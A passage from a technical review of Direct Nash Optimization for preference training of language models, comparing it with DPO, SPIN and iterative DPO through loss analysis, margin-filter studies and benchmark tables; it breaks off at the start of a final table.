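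A pair with a difference of 0.6 reaches a target of 0.95 at $c = 5$, but a pair with a difference of 0.2 needs $c = 15$ to reach the same target. The coefficient in the loss grows with $c$, and Rosset and colleagues warn that a large coefficient worsens the error bound. They therefore discard pairs with small differences, so that a moderate $c$ is enough for the rest.

The bound grows rapidly with $c$ when $c$ is carried through the proof. The step that inverts the logistic function contributes a factor of about 3.7 without rescaling and $1/(1-\sigma(c))$ with it, which is about 149 for $c = 5$ and 3.3 million for $c = 15$. The bound contains the square of this factor, so rescaling increases it about 1,600-fold for $c = 5$ and about 770-billion-fold for $c = 15$.

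Instead of setting the target to 1, a developer could put the estimated win rates into the soft-target loss. The loss is linear in the target, and the logistic function is almost straight between −1 and 1, so random errors in the estimates would largely average out over many pairs. But the signal in each pair is weak and the noise is large, so this could take a lot of data.

A filter also protects against grading errors. If each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one point, the annotator will misorder two answers that truly differ by one point 24% of the time. The error rate falls to 8% for a true difference of two points and 2% for three. This benefit doesn't depend on the approximation of the soft target, so it would also apply to ordinary DPO.

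### A loss with no finite minimum

Setting the target to 1 changes where training ends. Write $z = \beta g$ for the scaled log-ratio gap. The slope of the DPO loss on one pair is

$$\frac{d}{dz}\big[-\log \sigma(z)\big] = -\sigma(-z),$$

which is negative for every $z$. As the derivation in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) shows, the weight of a pair shrinks steadily as its gap widens. It never reaches zero, however, so a larger gap always lowers the loss. The slope of the soft-target loss is $\sigma(z) - p$, which is zero when $\sigma(z) = p$. Beyond that point, widening the gap raises the loss.

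The following values use $\beta = 0.1$ and a soft target of 0.953, the value for a win-rate difference of 0.6 at $c = 5$:

| Log-ratio gap $g$ | DPO loss | Soft-target loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 10 | 0.313 | 0.361 |
| 30 | 0.049 | 0.191 (minimum) |
| 60 | 0.002 | 0.287 |
| 100 | 0.00005 | 0.474 |

The two losses behave alike at first, but at a gap of 30, where the soft-target loss has its minimum, the DPO loss still pushes the gap wider with about a tenth of its initial strength.

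Conflicting labels would give the DPO loss a finite minimum. If nine of ten annotators preferred the same answer and training used all ten labels, the average DPO loss would equal the soft-target loss with $p = 0.9$. In practical DNO, each pair gets one label, and all labels for a prompt come from one set of scores, so they never contradict each other. The filter also removes close pairs, which would be the most likely to get conflicting labels if graded repeatedly.

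DPO has a known weakness in this situation. According to *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023), the designers of a rival loss, IPO (Identity Preference Optimization), argue that DPO overfits when preferences are deterministic or nearly so, and that its KL penalty then stops having an effect. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) describes IPO as a response to overfitting in methods that rely on the Bradley-Terry model. IPO fits the log-ratio gap to a finite value, so it does not reward widening the gap beyond that value.

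Rosset and colleagues mention the overfitting problem in their review of related work and limit training to one pass over new pairs to prevent it. In the Microsoft Research talk, Rosset says the update can use "DPO or IPO or others", so DNO doesn't depend on the DPO loss. With DPO, however, the size of each step depends on both $\beta$ and when training stops, whereas in the ideal algorithm it depends only on $\eta$.

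### Weak points in the approximation

The filter uses rubric scores, but the theory concerns win rates, and the two can differ widely. If one answer scores 6 and the other five score 5, the best answer has an estimated win rate of 1.0 and each of the others has 0.4, a difference of 0.6. These estimates stay the same if the other five score 1, although the best answer's lead grows from one point to five. Tsai and colleagues call the margin filter a modelling approximation and say they have not measured how valid it is.

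The relaxed margin also weakens the argument for the filter. Three of the ten pairs in the example have a lead of one point and an estimated win-rate difference of 0.3, so their soft target is only 0.82 even at $c = 5$.

Another difficulty is the coefficient $\beta$, which Rosset and colleagues expect rescaling to make larger than $\eta$. With $\eta = 0.5$, as in the earlier small game, $c = 5$ would give $\beta = 2.5$. But after brief searches, Rosset and colleagues settled on 0.05 or 0.1, and Tsai and colleagues used 0.1.

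The theory does not fix $\eta$, so a small $\beta$ doesn't contradict it. But if $\beta = 0.1$ and $c = 5$, then $\eta$ is 0.02, and for two responses whose win rates differ by 0.6, the ideal update multiplies the odds between them by $e^{30}$. For a 300-token answer, the log-ratio gap changes by only 0.1 per token, which a network could plausibly achieve. This is still an enormous step for the whole policy, and the case for on-policy sampling assumes small steps. One pass of training may well stop long before the policy gets that far. Tsai and colleagues suggest testing the scaling argument by varying $\beta$ at a fixed margin, which they did not do in their own runs.

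Like any scores, the grades also cannot represent a cycle among three answers to one prompt. If the annotator gives all three the same score, the algorithm forms no pairs. Otherwise, at least one of the annotator's preferences is lost or reversed. Direct comparisons would give each answer one win and one loss, so all three would have the same win rate.

Preferences could still form cycles across queries, because GPT-4 Turbo grades the candidates side by side and may score an answer differently depending on the others. This is why Rosset and colleagues call it a "best-effort general preference model". But it is prompted to score each answer separately against fixed criteria. To the extent that it does so, the game reduces to maximizing a fixed score.

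### Two experiments on the filter

Rosset and colleagues tested filtering with offline DPO on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 60,000 prompts with answers from several models and grades from GPT-4. They trained one model on all 63,000 preference pairs and another on only the 42,000 pairs in which the preferred answer scored at least one point higher on a ten-point scale. After one epoch, the model trained on filtered pairs had a raw win rate of 11.60% on AlpacaEval 2.0, against 9.60% for the other, even though it had trained for fewer steps.

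The difference is small for a benchmark with 805 prompts. If the two evaluations were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.5 points. Each condition had only one run, and the paper gives no length-controlled figures for either. The experiment also differs from DNO's own filter because the answers came from other models, the scale was different, and the preferred answer did not need a minimum score.

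Tsai and colleagues tested the margin within DNO itself, with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as the student and GPT-4o as annotator, opponent and judge. They required a minimum margin of one to five points:

| Minimum margin | LC win rate | Raw win rate | Selected pairs | Average score, preferred / rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.60% | 41.23% | 148,764 | 5.78 / 3.70 |
| 2 | 37.72% | 42.92% | 55,402 | 5.81 / 3.39 |
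| 3 | 38.99% | 43.54% | 24,926 | 5.79 / 2.01 |
| 4 | 37.38% | 40.98% | 13,575 | 5.82 / 1.42 |
| 5 | 38.13% | 41.93% | 1,815 | 5.97 / 0.92 |

The LC win rates span only 2.4 points, while the number of pairs falls by a factor of 82. All five runs did better than the untrained student, which scored 31.71%. At a batch size of 32, one pass over 1,815 pairs takes 57 updates, fewer than the 100 updates of learning-rate warmup. Surprisingly, so little training did as well as a pass over 148,764 pairs. One explanation is that a few very clear pairs are enough to teach the student most of what the annotator rewards. Another is that most of the extra pairs add little, because many share the same prompts and answers.

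The sweep doesn't show whether filtering is necessary, since even the loosest setting required a preferred score of 5 and a margin of one point. It also can't separate the effect of a wider margin from that of less data, and each setting had only one run. Tsai and colleagues used separate code for this sweep and limited training to 2,000 steps per iteration. Their full procedure reached 43.90% in another set of ablation runs with the same two-point margin, so differences between pipelines can be larger than any effect of the margin in this sweep.

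### Margins in other training pipelines

Studies of other preference-training methods provide more controlled evidence. *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) used the same number of pairs, 5,000, for each range of score gaps. On SysBench, which tests how well models follow system instructions, the models satisfied 80.9% of constraints after training on gaps of one point, 82.9% with gaps of two and 83.2% with gaps of at least three. The paper attributes the advantage of larger gaps to clearer training signals and less sensitivity to the judge's mistakes. Most of the improvement on SysBench came between one point and two, but the largest gaps had a clearer lead on the other benchmark, Multi-IF. An image-generation study, *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization* (2025), also found that pairs with the smallest margins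 made DPO worse.

But the largest possible margin isn't necessarily best. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) drew 200 answers per prompt from each of four models and scored them with a reward model. They chose answers at seven points of the score distribution and trained on each of the 21 possible pairings. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, pairing answers two standard deviations above and below the mean worked best, with an LC win rate of 48.18%. Pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest did about three points worse. When the preferred answer was two standard deviations above the mean and the rejected one was only one above it, the LC win rate was 34.63%.

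Pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring answers also had the lowest training loss, which Xiao and colleagues see as a possible sign of overfitting. A loss that keeps falling as the gap widens could produce this pattern. The problem may be less serious for DNO because it samples only five answers. Xiao and colleagues recommend using the lowest-scoring of five random samples as the rejected answer. If scores are normally distributed, this answer is on average only 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, so it is rarely extreme.

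DNO keeps pairs with a large difference in the annotator's scores, whereas some studies select pairs with a small margin of a different kind. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025), the margin measures how strongly a model already trained with DPO favours the preferred answer, relative to its own reference model. Keeping the 10% of pairs with the smallest margins matched or beat training on the full dataset in most cases. A small margin of this kind means the model can still learn from the pair, while a small difference in an annotator's scores means the label may be wrong. *Less is More* (2025) found only a weak correlation between the two kinds of margin, and it gives low priority to pairs with a small margin from any source.

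*Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) combines both criteria by subtracting the model's margin from the annotator's. The highest-scoring pairs have a clear difference in quality that the model's margin does not yet reflect. Keeping the top 40% of pairs by this measure beat keeping a random 40% by 2.5 LC points on one model and 6.2 on another. At the start of each DNO iteration, the model's margin relative to its reference is zero for every pair, so the combined measure ranks pairs by the annotator's margin alone, as DNO's filter does.

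A wide margin does not guarantee a correct label. Huang and colleagues give an example in which the reward model preferred the wrong answer by 6.2 points. A large-margin filter would keep such a pair, because it mainly removes random errors near a tie, not errors where the annotator scores the wrong answer much higher.

*Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) proves that DPO converges faster with more large-margin pairs, provided that the reward and the policy agree on which response is better. *ξ-DPO* (2026), which builds a margin into the loss, found that the right value depends on how widely rewards are spread in the dataset, so DNO's two-point margin may need adjusting for an annotator that uses the scale differently. Together, these studies support excluding near-ties but give much less reason to prefer a three-point margin to a two-point one.

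### The relation to iterative DPO

Practical DNO samples answers, labels pairs, applies the DPO loss and repeats. Developers were already doing this and called it iterative DPO. Rosset and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm "can be described as an iterative version of the DPO algorithm" and say the similarity is deliberate. They also call Self-Rewarding Language Models very similar in practice, except that it uses the student as its own annotator.

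They argue that the difference is real, starting with the general framework. Ideal DNO accepts any preference function, works with other sampling schemes and extends to the anchored game. They also derive the KL penalty differently. In DNO it comes from no-regret learning, where it keeps successive policies close enough for their average to approach equilibrium. In DPO and PPO, they argue, it stands in for a limit on total variation distance that ensures steady improvement. For the practical algorithm, they emphasize the design choices, especially rankings based on pairwise win rates. They conclude that "a meticulously designed iterative DPO algorithm" could approach the Nash equilibrium of any general preference function.

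Tsai and colleagues describe practical DNO as an iterative, on-policy form of DPO that differs in how it builds the pairs. They compare it with online DPO, in which the model writes two answers per prompt, an annotator picks the better one and training continues immediately. DNO adds the rubric with a minimum margin, more candidates per prompt and the teacher's answers. It also replaces the reference policy in every iteration, while online DPO keeps it fixed. In their view, the margin filter helps the contrastive loss approximate the soft-target loss but isn't needed to reach a Nash equilibrium.

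When each answer has a fixed score, ranking answers by win rate and ranking them by score give the same order. An iterative DPO run that used the rubric as a reward, with the same margin rule, would therefore select the same pairs and minimize the same loss. The game gives a reason to replace the reference policy and compare the student with itself, but it does not change the training data.

The two methods would behave differently if the annotator made real pairwise comparisons and its preferences contained cycles. A response's rank could then change as the policy changed, which cannot happen with fixed scores. Even then, the guarantee of approaching equilibrium applies to the average of the policies, while Algorithm 2 returns a single policy. Tsai and colleagues say they did not test cyclic preferences, and the experiments by Rosset and colleagues do not isolate them either.

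## Three iterations on UltraFeedback: the schedule and the results

Rosset and colleagues compared practical DNO with other training methods, using the same starting model and prompts for each. The student was Orca-2.5, a 7-billion-parameter model that Microsoft made by fine-tuning Mistral 7B on instruction data. GPT-4 Turbo was the teacher and annotator during training, and the judge and opponent on AlpacaEval 2.0. Current models are far stronger than both Orca-2.5 and GPT-4 Turbo, so the scores are useful only for comparing the methods with one another.

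### The schedule

Rosset and colleagues split UltraFeedback's roughly 60,000 prompts into three parts of just under 20,000 and ran one iteration of practical DNO on each. The student trained in one iteration answered the prompts in the next part.

One reason for the split is to avoid overfitting. If iteration 2 reused the prompts of iteration 1, the student would be answering questions it had just trained on, and its answers might differ from those it gives to new questions. The limit of one pass over new pairs is also meant to avoid overfitting.

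As in the ideal update, the current student also becomes the reference policy at the start of each iteration. Under exact training, a reference fixed at Orca-2.5 would limit how far the student could move in total, as the anchor does in the anchored version of DNO. But replacing the reference leaves no penalty for moving away from Orca-2.5, so flaws can build up along with improvements.

The learning rate was $5 \times 10^{-5}$ in most of the experiments. Rosset and colleagues found that it had to be lower in later iterations, but they do not give the later values or a reason. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) used a similar schedule for SPIN, a related method introduced in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*. They cut the learning rate to a fifth of its earlier value for the last two of four iterations because training was nearing its end.

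From iteration 2 onward, the training data also include old pairs: at most 30% of those from the previous iteration, at most 15% from the one before, and so on. The old pairs are meant to keep the student from returning to behaviour that earlier pairs had penalized, and in the ablations by Tsai and colleagues, scores fell without them. If the percentages apply only to each iteration's new pairs, iteration 2 used up to 18,000 old pairs alongside 103,000 new ones, and iteration 3 used up to 40,000 alongside 50,000.

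The student does not answer the old prompts again, so the old pairs contain answers by earlier policies. The loss measures every pair's log-ratio gap from the new reference, so an old pair's gap restarts at zero even if earlier training widened it. Suppose iteration 1 widened a pair's gap to 30. With $\beta = 0.1$, the pair's gradient weight has fallen to $\sigma(-3)$, or about 0.05. When the pair returns in iteration 2, its weight is back to 0.5. Look-back therefore tends to strengthen old preferences rather than just preserve them.

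### The scores

The results include a second benchmark, MT-Bench, with 80 two-turn questions. For each answer, GPT-4 writes a justification and then gives a score from 1 to 10.

| Method | Training | LC win rate | Raw win rate | Average length (characters) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orca-2.5 (starting model) | – | 10.76% | 6.99% | 1,174 | 6.88 |
| Further supervised training | 4 epochs | 11.62% | 7.96% | 1,420 | 6.92 |
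| Offline DPO | 4 epochs | 19.49% | 18.22% | 1,884 | 7.38 |
| SPIN | 3 iterations | 16.18% | 16.13% | 1,922 | 7.55 |
| DNO-Restrictive | 3 iterations | 21.61% | 19.21% | 1,795 | 7.46 |
| DNO-Lookahead | 1 epoch | 18.58% | 18.28% | 1,907 | 7.70 |
| DNO | 3 iterations | 22.59% | 24.97% | 2,228 | 7.48 |

DNO has the highest win rates, but offline DPO achieves most of the same improvement without any new answers from the student. Offline DPO gains 8.7 LC points over the starting model, compared with 11.8 for DNO, and 11.2 raw points, compared with 18.0 for DNO.

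Further supervised training on UltraFeedback's preferred answers, with GPT-4 Turbo's answer substituted wherever another model wrote the preferred one, barely helped. Rosset and colleagues conclude that a model learns more from the difference between a good and a bad answer than from the good answer alone. But this supervised baseline may also have been weak. Two more epochs of Orca-2.5's original fine-tuning raised the LC win rate to 15.90%, well above the 11.62% from four epochs on UltraFeedback. All the methods in the table started from the first epoch of that original fine-tuning, so DNO's LC lead over the fully fine-tuned Orca-2.5 is 6.7 points.

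The comparison with offline DPO is the main evidence for training on the student's own answers. DNO had more training than offline DPO, measured in pairs. Its three iterations produced about 214,000 new pairs, or up to 272,000 with look-back, while offline DPO's four passes over the 42,000 pairs left in UltraFeedback after filtering come to 168,000. Rosset and colleagues point out that each DNO iteration used only a third of the prompts, while offline DPO had four passes over the whole dataset. DNO also used a different grading rubric and added a GPT-4 Turbo answer for every prompt, so the pairs differed in more than who wrote the answers.

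In the Microsoft Research talk, Rosset concludes that self-improving training is better than offline contrastive training. SPIN is an exception, since it also samples from the current student in every iteration but scored below offline DPO on both win rates. Fresh samples evidently don't help much if their labels are poor.

The gains were also uneven across iterations. Tsai and colleagues give raw win rates of about 10% after iteration 1 and about 21% after iteration 2. Iteration 1 did slightly worse than a single epoch of offline DPO on filtered pairs (11.60%), and iteration 2 brought more than half of the total improvement.

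Rosset and colleagues also compare DNO with a 70-billion-parameter model trained by the Self-Rewarding method. That model had a raw win rate of 20.44% after three iterations. They attribute DNO's advantage at least partly to a better annotator. The Self-Rewarding model graded its own answers, and its agreement with human labels rose from 65% to 80% during training. There is no such figure for GPT-4 Turbo, DNO's annotator, and the two models started from different base models, so this comparison is much less controlled than the others.

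### Which answer may win a pair

SPIN, DNO-Restrictive and DNO all sample five answers per prompt from the current student. They differ in which answers can be the preferred one in a training pair:

- SPIN always prefers the gold response to every student answer, without any grading.
- DNO-Restrictive has the annotator grade all the answers, but keeps only pairs in which the gold response wins.
- DNO also keeps pairs in which a student answer beats the gold response or another student answer.

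Chen and colleagues designed SPIN for cases where there is no annotator, only a dataset of good answers. They frame it as a game in which the new model learns to tell the dataset's answers from those of its predecessor. In the notation used so far, they prove that if training reaches the minimum of the loss, and the model can represent the result, the next policy is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{gold}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta},$$

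where $\pi_{\mathrm{gold}}$ is the distribution of the dataset's answers. The quality of a response does not appear in this formula. Suppose everyone prefers answer A to answer B, the teacher gives A 60% of the time, and the student already gives it 80% of the time. With $\beta = 2$, one SPIN update lowers the student's rate to 71%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed target puts a ceiling on the student's performance.

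DNO-Restrictive avoids some of this harm by dropping pairs where the gold response does not clearly win. By iteration 3, its student's answers averaged a grade of 5.21, compared with 4.87 for the gold responses, and only 9,900 pairs passed the filter. SPIN's rule would have made about 100,000 pairs from the same number of prompts, and the gold response would not have clearly won in roughly nine tenths of them. But DNO-Restrictive still learns nothing from the cases where the student does better.

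DNO-Restrictive, which checks whether the teacher's answer is really better, raises the LC win rate by 5.4 points over SPIN and the raw win rate by 3.1. DNO, which also lets the student's answer win, adds only 1.0 point to the LC win rate but 5.8 to the raw win rate. Checking the teacher's answer therefore has the larger effect once length is taken into account. DNO's answers are 24% longer than DNO-Restrictive's, and DNO is the only method in the table whose raw win rate exceeds its LC win rate.

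With 805 prompts, the standard error of the difference between two independent raw win rates of this size is at most about 2.1 points. The raw lead of 5.8 points is therefore unlikely to be evaluation noise, although another training run could give a different result. A one-point LC lead is too small for a firm conclusion. Rosset and colleagues call it imperative to "allow the student to become the teacher", but their argument rests mainly on the raw scores. Tsai and colleagues later found the same LC ordering of the three rules with a different student.

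The two comparisons also change more than the pair rule. DNO-Restrictive had about 70,000 new pairs over three iterations, a third as many as DNO, so part of its deficit may come from less training. The first batch of data also differs, without explanation. Both runs began with the same student and have the same reported average grades, so the same margin rule should give the same number of pairs won by the teacher, but the paper lists 42,400 for DNO-Restrictive and 30,700 for DNO.

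The experiment also doesn't show SPIN at its best. Chen and colleagues used a peak learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$, a hundredth of the rate Rosset and colleagues report for most of their experiments. Chen and colleagues also made two passes per iteration and replayed all of the previous iteration's synthetic data. Microsoft's version is better read as a test of SPIN's labelling rule within DNO's pipeline.

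### The student's answers overtake the teacher's

As DNO's student improved, the training data changed. Each row below describes the answers that the student wrote at the start of an iteration and the new pairs that came from them:

| Data for | Average grade, student | Average grade, teacher | Teacher beats student | Student beats teacher | Student beats student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iteration 1 | 3.46 | 4.99 | 30,700 | 4,200 | 25,900 |
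| Iteration 2 | 4.61 | 4.62 | 20,300 | 19,400 | 62,900 |
| Iteration 3 | 5.25 | 4.59 | 7,100 | 32,400 | 10,900 |

In iteration 1, the teacher's answer won half of the new pairs, and the student's answer beat the teacher's in 7%. By iteration 3, the student's answer beat the teacher's in 64% of new pairs. The average number of the student's five answers to a prompt that beat the gold response rose from 0.49 in the first batch to 1.90 in the last.

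Pairs of two student answers rose to 61% of the new pairs in iteration 2, then fell to 22% in iteration 3. In iteration 3, only about one in twenty of the possible student-student pairs qualified, even though a one-point lead is enough when the better answer scores 5 or 6. Most of the student's answers to a given prompt must therefore have had the same grade. In DNO's theory, the reward is a win rate against the student's own answers. By the last iteration, the data contained little information about that win rate, and most of the training signal came from comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo.

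The teacher's average grade falls from 4.99 to 4.59, although its answers never change. Rosset and colleagues say they don't know whether this is a harmless artifact or a sign of a deeper problem. Tsai and colleagues saw the same decline in their own runs and could not separate two possible causes. Each iteration uses different prompts, which may be harder, and the annotator grades all six answers side by side, so better student answers may make the teacher's look worse.

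Microsoft's figures for DNO-Restrictive help to separate them. Its three batches contain the same numbers of prompts as DNO's, which suggests that both runs used the same parts in the same order. If so, the annotator graded the same gold responses to the same prompts in both runs, and only the student answers beside them differed. The gold responses averaged 4.77 in iteration 2 and 4.87 in iteration 3 of DNO-Restrictive, compared with 4.62 and 4.59 in DNO. Harder prompts cannot explain these differences, and with nearly 20,000 prompts per batch, chance is unlikely to either. At least part of the decline therefore seems to come from relative grading. If it does, a grade of 5 has no fixed meaning, although the filter uses it as an absolute threshold.

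The grades also favour the student much more than the benchmark does. In the data for iteration 3, the student beats the teacher 4.6 times as often as the reverse, but the model from this iteration won only 25% of its comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0. The relaxed margin for student answers explains some of the gap because, as Tsai and colleagues note, it inflates the student's count. But the average grades, which the margin does not affect, also put the student ahead by 0.66 points. The remaining differences are in the prompts and the method of judging. AlpacaEval's judge chooses directly between two answers, while the annotator applies a rubric. A student can evidently learn to satisfy the rubric better than its teacher and still lose most direct comparisons.

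### The same pairs in one shuffled pass

Rosset and colleagues tested whether DNO's iterations only serve to gather pairs, in which case a developer could train on all the pairs at once. In this test, called DNO-Lookahead, they ran DNO for three iterations, pooled and shuffled all the pairs, and trained the original Orca-2.5 on them for one epoch.

Training the student on all the pairs from DNO's run at once gave a raw win rate of 18.28%, compared with 24.97% for DNO, and an LC win rate 4.0 points lower than DNO's. Both figures are close to those of ordinary offline DPO, so the pooled pairs apparently helped no more than UltraFeedback's existing answers. Many of these pairs come from later students and contain answers that Orca-2.5 would rarely write.

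DNO-Lookahead changes several things at once. The pairs arrive in random order, the reference policy stays at Orca-2.5, and the learning rate is no longer set by iteration. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, isolated the effect of order. They trained 770-million-parameter models with the IPO loss and saved every batch of labelled pairs that an online run produced. Training on the saved batches in their original order reproduces the online run, because the model sees the same data at each step. In random order, the same batches gave little improvement over ordinary offline training, even after a search over learning rates and penalty strengths. The reference model never changed, so the difference came from the order alone. The one likely exception among the four datasets came from Chat Arena, where shuffled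 training came much closer to the online result.

To address the possible objection that shuffling moves poor early answers to the end of training, Tang and colleagues also built a dataset entirely from the finished online model's answers, which were much better than the starting model's. Offline training on these answers improved the starting model only slightly. Data from a policy close to the one being trained did help, which supports sampling again after each update.

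The samples need not be perfectly fresh, however. Tang and colleagues saw no loss with mild shuffling, and performance dropped only when the shuffling was more extensive. This is encouraging for DNO, whose data become slightly stale during each iteration. Chen and colleagues also found that new samples helped with SPIN. Extra epochs on the first iteration's data soon brought little improvement and never matched the result of a second iteration.

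On MT-Bench, however, DNO-Lookahead scored 7.70 and DNO 7.48. Rosset and colleagues give AlpacaEval more weight because it has ten times as many prompts. If MT-Bench scores have a standard deviation of about two points across questions, the standard error of an 80-question average is about 0.22, as large as the difference between the two methods. DNO-Lookahead's lead comes entirely from the first turn, where it scored 8.09 to DNO's 7.62, while the second-turn scores are almost equal. Still, DNO ranks below both DNO-Lookahead and SPIN on MT-Bench, so the case for its schedule depends on AlpacaEval.

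### A spike in length after the first iteration

The starting model's answers to the training prompts averaged 162 words. With DNO, the average rose to 671 words after iteration 1 and fell to 361 after iteration 2. With DNO-Restrictive, it rose only to 359 words and then fell to 256. Since both runs began with the same student, DNO's larger increase probably comes from the pairs in which a student answer wins, which only DNO includes.

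In one of the paper's sample outputs, Orca-2.5 answered a question about when the earth will run out of fresh water with a single paragraph on the water cycle. After iteration 1, the student discussed the global water crisis over several paragraphs, summed up, added another point, wrote a second conclusion that repeated the first, and finished with two references and four notes about the limits of the answer. After iteration 3, it wrote only four paragraphs but still stated three times that the earth will not run out.

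The spike is surprising because the annotator's rubric rewards brevity. Rosset and colleagues consider it computation wasted on "a spurious signal" and wish they could control it better. The rubric may have caused the later decline. Between iterations 2 and 3, the average length fell by almost half while the student's average grade rose from 4.61 to 5.25. The answers written after iteration 1 also varied widely in length, with a standard deviation of 546 words, which would have given the annotator many chances to prefer a shorter answer. No experiment tested this explanation. Even after the decline, the student's answers were more than twice as long as at the start.

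### Better test scores, except in arithmetic

To check that DNO did not damage other abilities, Rosset and colleagues ran the six tests of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. The scores are shares of correct answers, or the equivalent measure for TruthfulQA:

| Test | Orca-2.5 | DNO, iteration 1 | DNO, iteration 2 | DNO, iteration 3 | SPIN, iteration 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
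| ARC-Challenge (science) | 0.609 | 0.657 | 0.663 | 0.672 | 0.668 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.635 | 0.572 | 0.562 | 0.542 | 0.448 |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 0.818 | 0.834 | 0.845 | 0.852 | 0.862 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 0.614 | 0.623 | 0.624 | 0.622 | 0.623 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.489 | 0.568 | 0.580 | 0.606 | 0.601 |
| WinoGrande (ambiguous pronouns) | 0.738 | 0.755 | 0.753 | 0.753 | 0.759 |
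| Average | 0.652 | 0.668 | 0.671 | 0.675 | 0.660 |

The average of the six tests rises from 0.652 to 0.675, mostly because TruthfulQA gains 11.7 points. The average of the other five rises by only about half a point, and one of them, GSM8K, loses 9.3 points. GSM8K has about 1,300 test problems, so a loss of this size is far outside sampling error. Two thirds of the loss occurred in iteration 1, when length also spiked.

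GSM8K often behaves differently from the other tests after preference training. *SimPO* (2024), which introduced another variant of DPO, found that GSM8K scores varied more across training methods than scores on the other five tests. It also cites work in which adding a supervised loss preserved mathematical performance. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) reports a drop on GSM8K for a version of Mistral 7B, and suggests that this happened because the training left out difficult examples and because GSM8K requires the final number in a fixed format.

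Both causes could apply to DNO. Its filter drops every prompt for which no answer scores at least 5, and the dropped prompts probably include the problems that even GPT-4 Turbo gets wrong. The format may matter because GSM8K is the only one of the six tests in which the model has to write out an answer, rather than assign probabilities to given options. A model that has learned to write long, conversational answers might solve a problem correctly but not give the number in the required form. The published scores do not separate formatting errors from arithmetic errors.

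SPIN's GSM8K accuracy fell twice as much as DNO's in Microsoft's experiment, so the drop is not specific to DNO's pair rule. In Chen and colleagues' original SPIN experiments, however, GSM8K accuracy rose from 26.8% to 39.0% over four iterations. Their starting model was much weaker at mathematics than Orca-2.5, which already solved 63.5% of the problems and so had more accuracy to lose. *LSC-DPO* (2026) tested a modified form of DPO on two model families and found no drop on GSM8K in either, so preference training does not necessarily reduce a model's accuracy at arithmetic.

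## Six iterations on 600,000 prompts: the 33% result and its cost

The 33% win rate against GPT-4 Turbo in the DNO paper's abstract is well above anything in the three-iteration run. It comes from a separate run, DNO-More-Data, in which Rosset and colleagues used about ten times as many prompts and six iterations.

The prompts came from six public datasets: UltraFeedback, UltraChat, EvolInstruct, the Orca-2 data, Anthropic's "helpful and harmless" (HH) data and MetaMathQA, a set of mathematics questions. GPT-4 Turbo wrote a gold response to each of the 600,000 prompts, replacing the datasets' own answers. Each iteration used a different portion of about 100,000 prompts. The student again started from the first epoch of Orca-2.5.

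Some training prompts may also be in the test. According to AlpacaEval's documentation, the HH data is one of five sources of its 805 instructions, and Rosset and colleagues do not report checking for shared prompts. If there were any, the student would have trained on GPT-4 Turbo's answers to the same questions on which it was later compared with GPT-4 Turbo. Overlap is unlikely to explain most of the gain, because the test also draws on four other sources.

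### An uneven climb

| Model | LC win rate | Raw win rate | Average length (characters) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orca-2.5, first epoch (start) | 10.76% | 6.99% | 1,174 | 6.88 |
| Iteration 1 | 8.96% | 10.67% | 2,795 | 6.53 |
| Iteration 2 | 14.61% | 16.94% | 2,782 | 7.42 |
| Iteration 3 | 21.81% | 26.74% | 2,539 | 7.21 |
| Iteration 4 | 22.93% | 29.08% | 3,033 | 7.24 |
| Iteration 5 | 32.06% | 34.98% | 2,856 | 6.75 |
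| Iteration 6 | 33.05% | 34.38% | 2,683 | 6.97 |

In the first iteration, the student's LC win rate and MT-Bench score fell, and its answers more than doubled in length. Its raw win rate rose, probably because the judge rewarded the extra length. The answers stayed long for the rest of the run. At the end they averaged 31% more characters than GPT-4 Turbo's answers, which average 2,049 characters according to Dubois and colleagues.

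Iteration 5 added 9.1 LC points, about two fifths of the total gain, whereas iterations 4 and 6 added about one point each. The raw win rate also rose by 5.9 points in iteration 5, about two and a half standard errors, so evaluation noise is unlikely to be the whole reason for the jump. Rosset and colleagues do not explain it. They also do not report the number of training pairs or the average grades in each iteration, which might have helped explain the jump, although they did so for the smaller run.

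In the Microsoft Research talk, Rosset said that the results "do not saturate" and improve with more iterations. The table supports this up to iteration 5. In iteration 6, the LC win rate rose by 1.0 point and the raw win rate fell by 0.6 points. Both changes are too small to interpret with 805 test prompts. The results may have saturated, or the improvement may have paused as it did in iteration 4.

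The MT-Bench results are much less favourable. The overall score peaked after iteration 2 and finished only 0.09 above the start. The first-turn score fell from 7.72 to 7.28, while the second-turn score rose from 6.02 to 6.65. Two more epochs of Orca-2.5's ordinary fine-tuning produced a higher overall score of 7.13.

MT-Bench, however, is not good at separating strong models. LMSYS (2024), the organisation behind Chatbot Arena, compared benchmarks on 20 leading models and found that MT-Bench separated only 22.6% of pairs at 95% confidence, compared with 83.2% for the LC win rate. A difference of a few tenths on MT-Bench therefore means little. But the student's LC win rate had tripled, and a general improvement that large would probably show even on MT-Bench. Some of the gain may be specific to direct comparison with GPT-4 Turbo.

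Rosset and colleagues report Open LLM Leaderboard results only for the smaller run, so it is unknown whether the mathematics prompts in the larger mixture prevented the loss of accuracy on GSM8K.

### The rise from 7% to 33%

The abstract describes "an absolute gain of 26%", from 7% to 33%. The 7% is the starting model's raw win rate, and the 33% is the final model's LC win rate. Like for like, the gains are:

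| Measure | Start | Iteration 6 | Gain in points |
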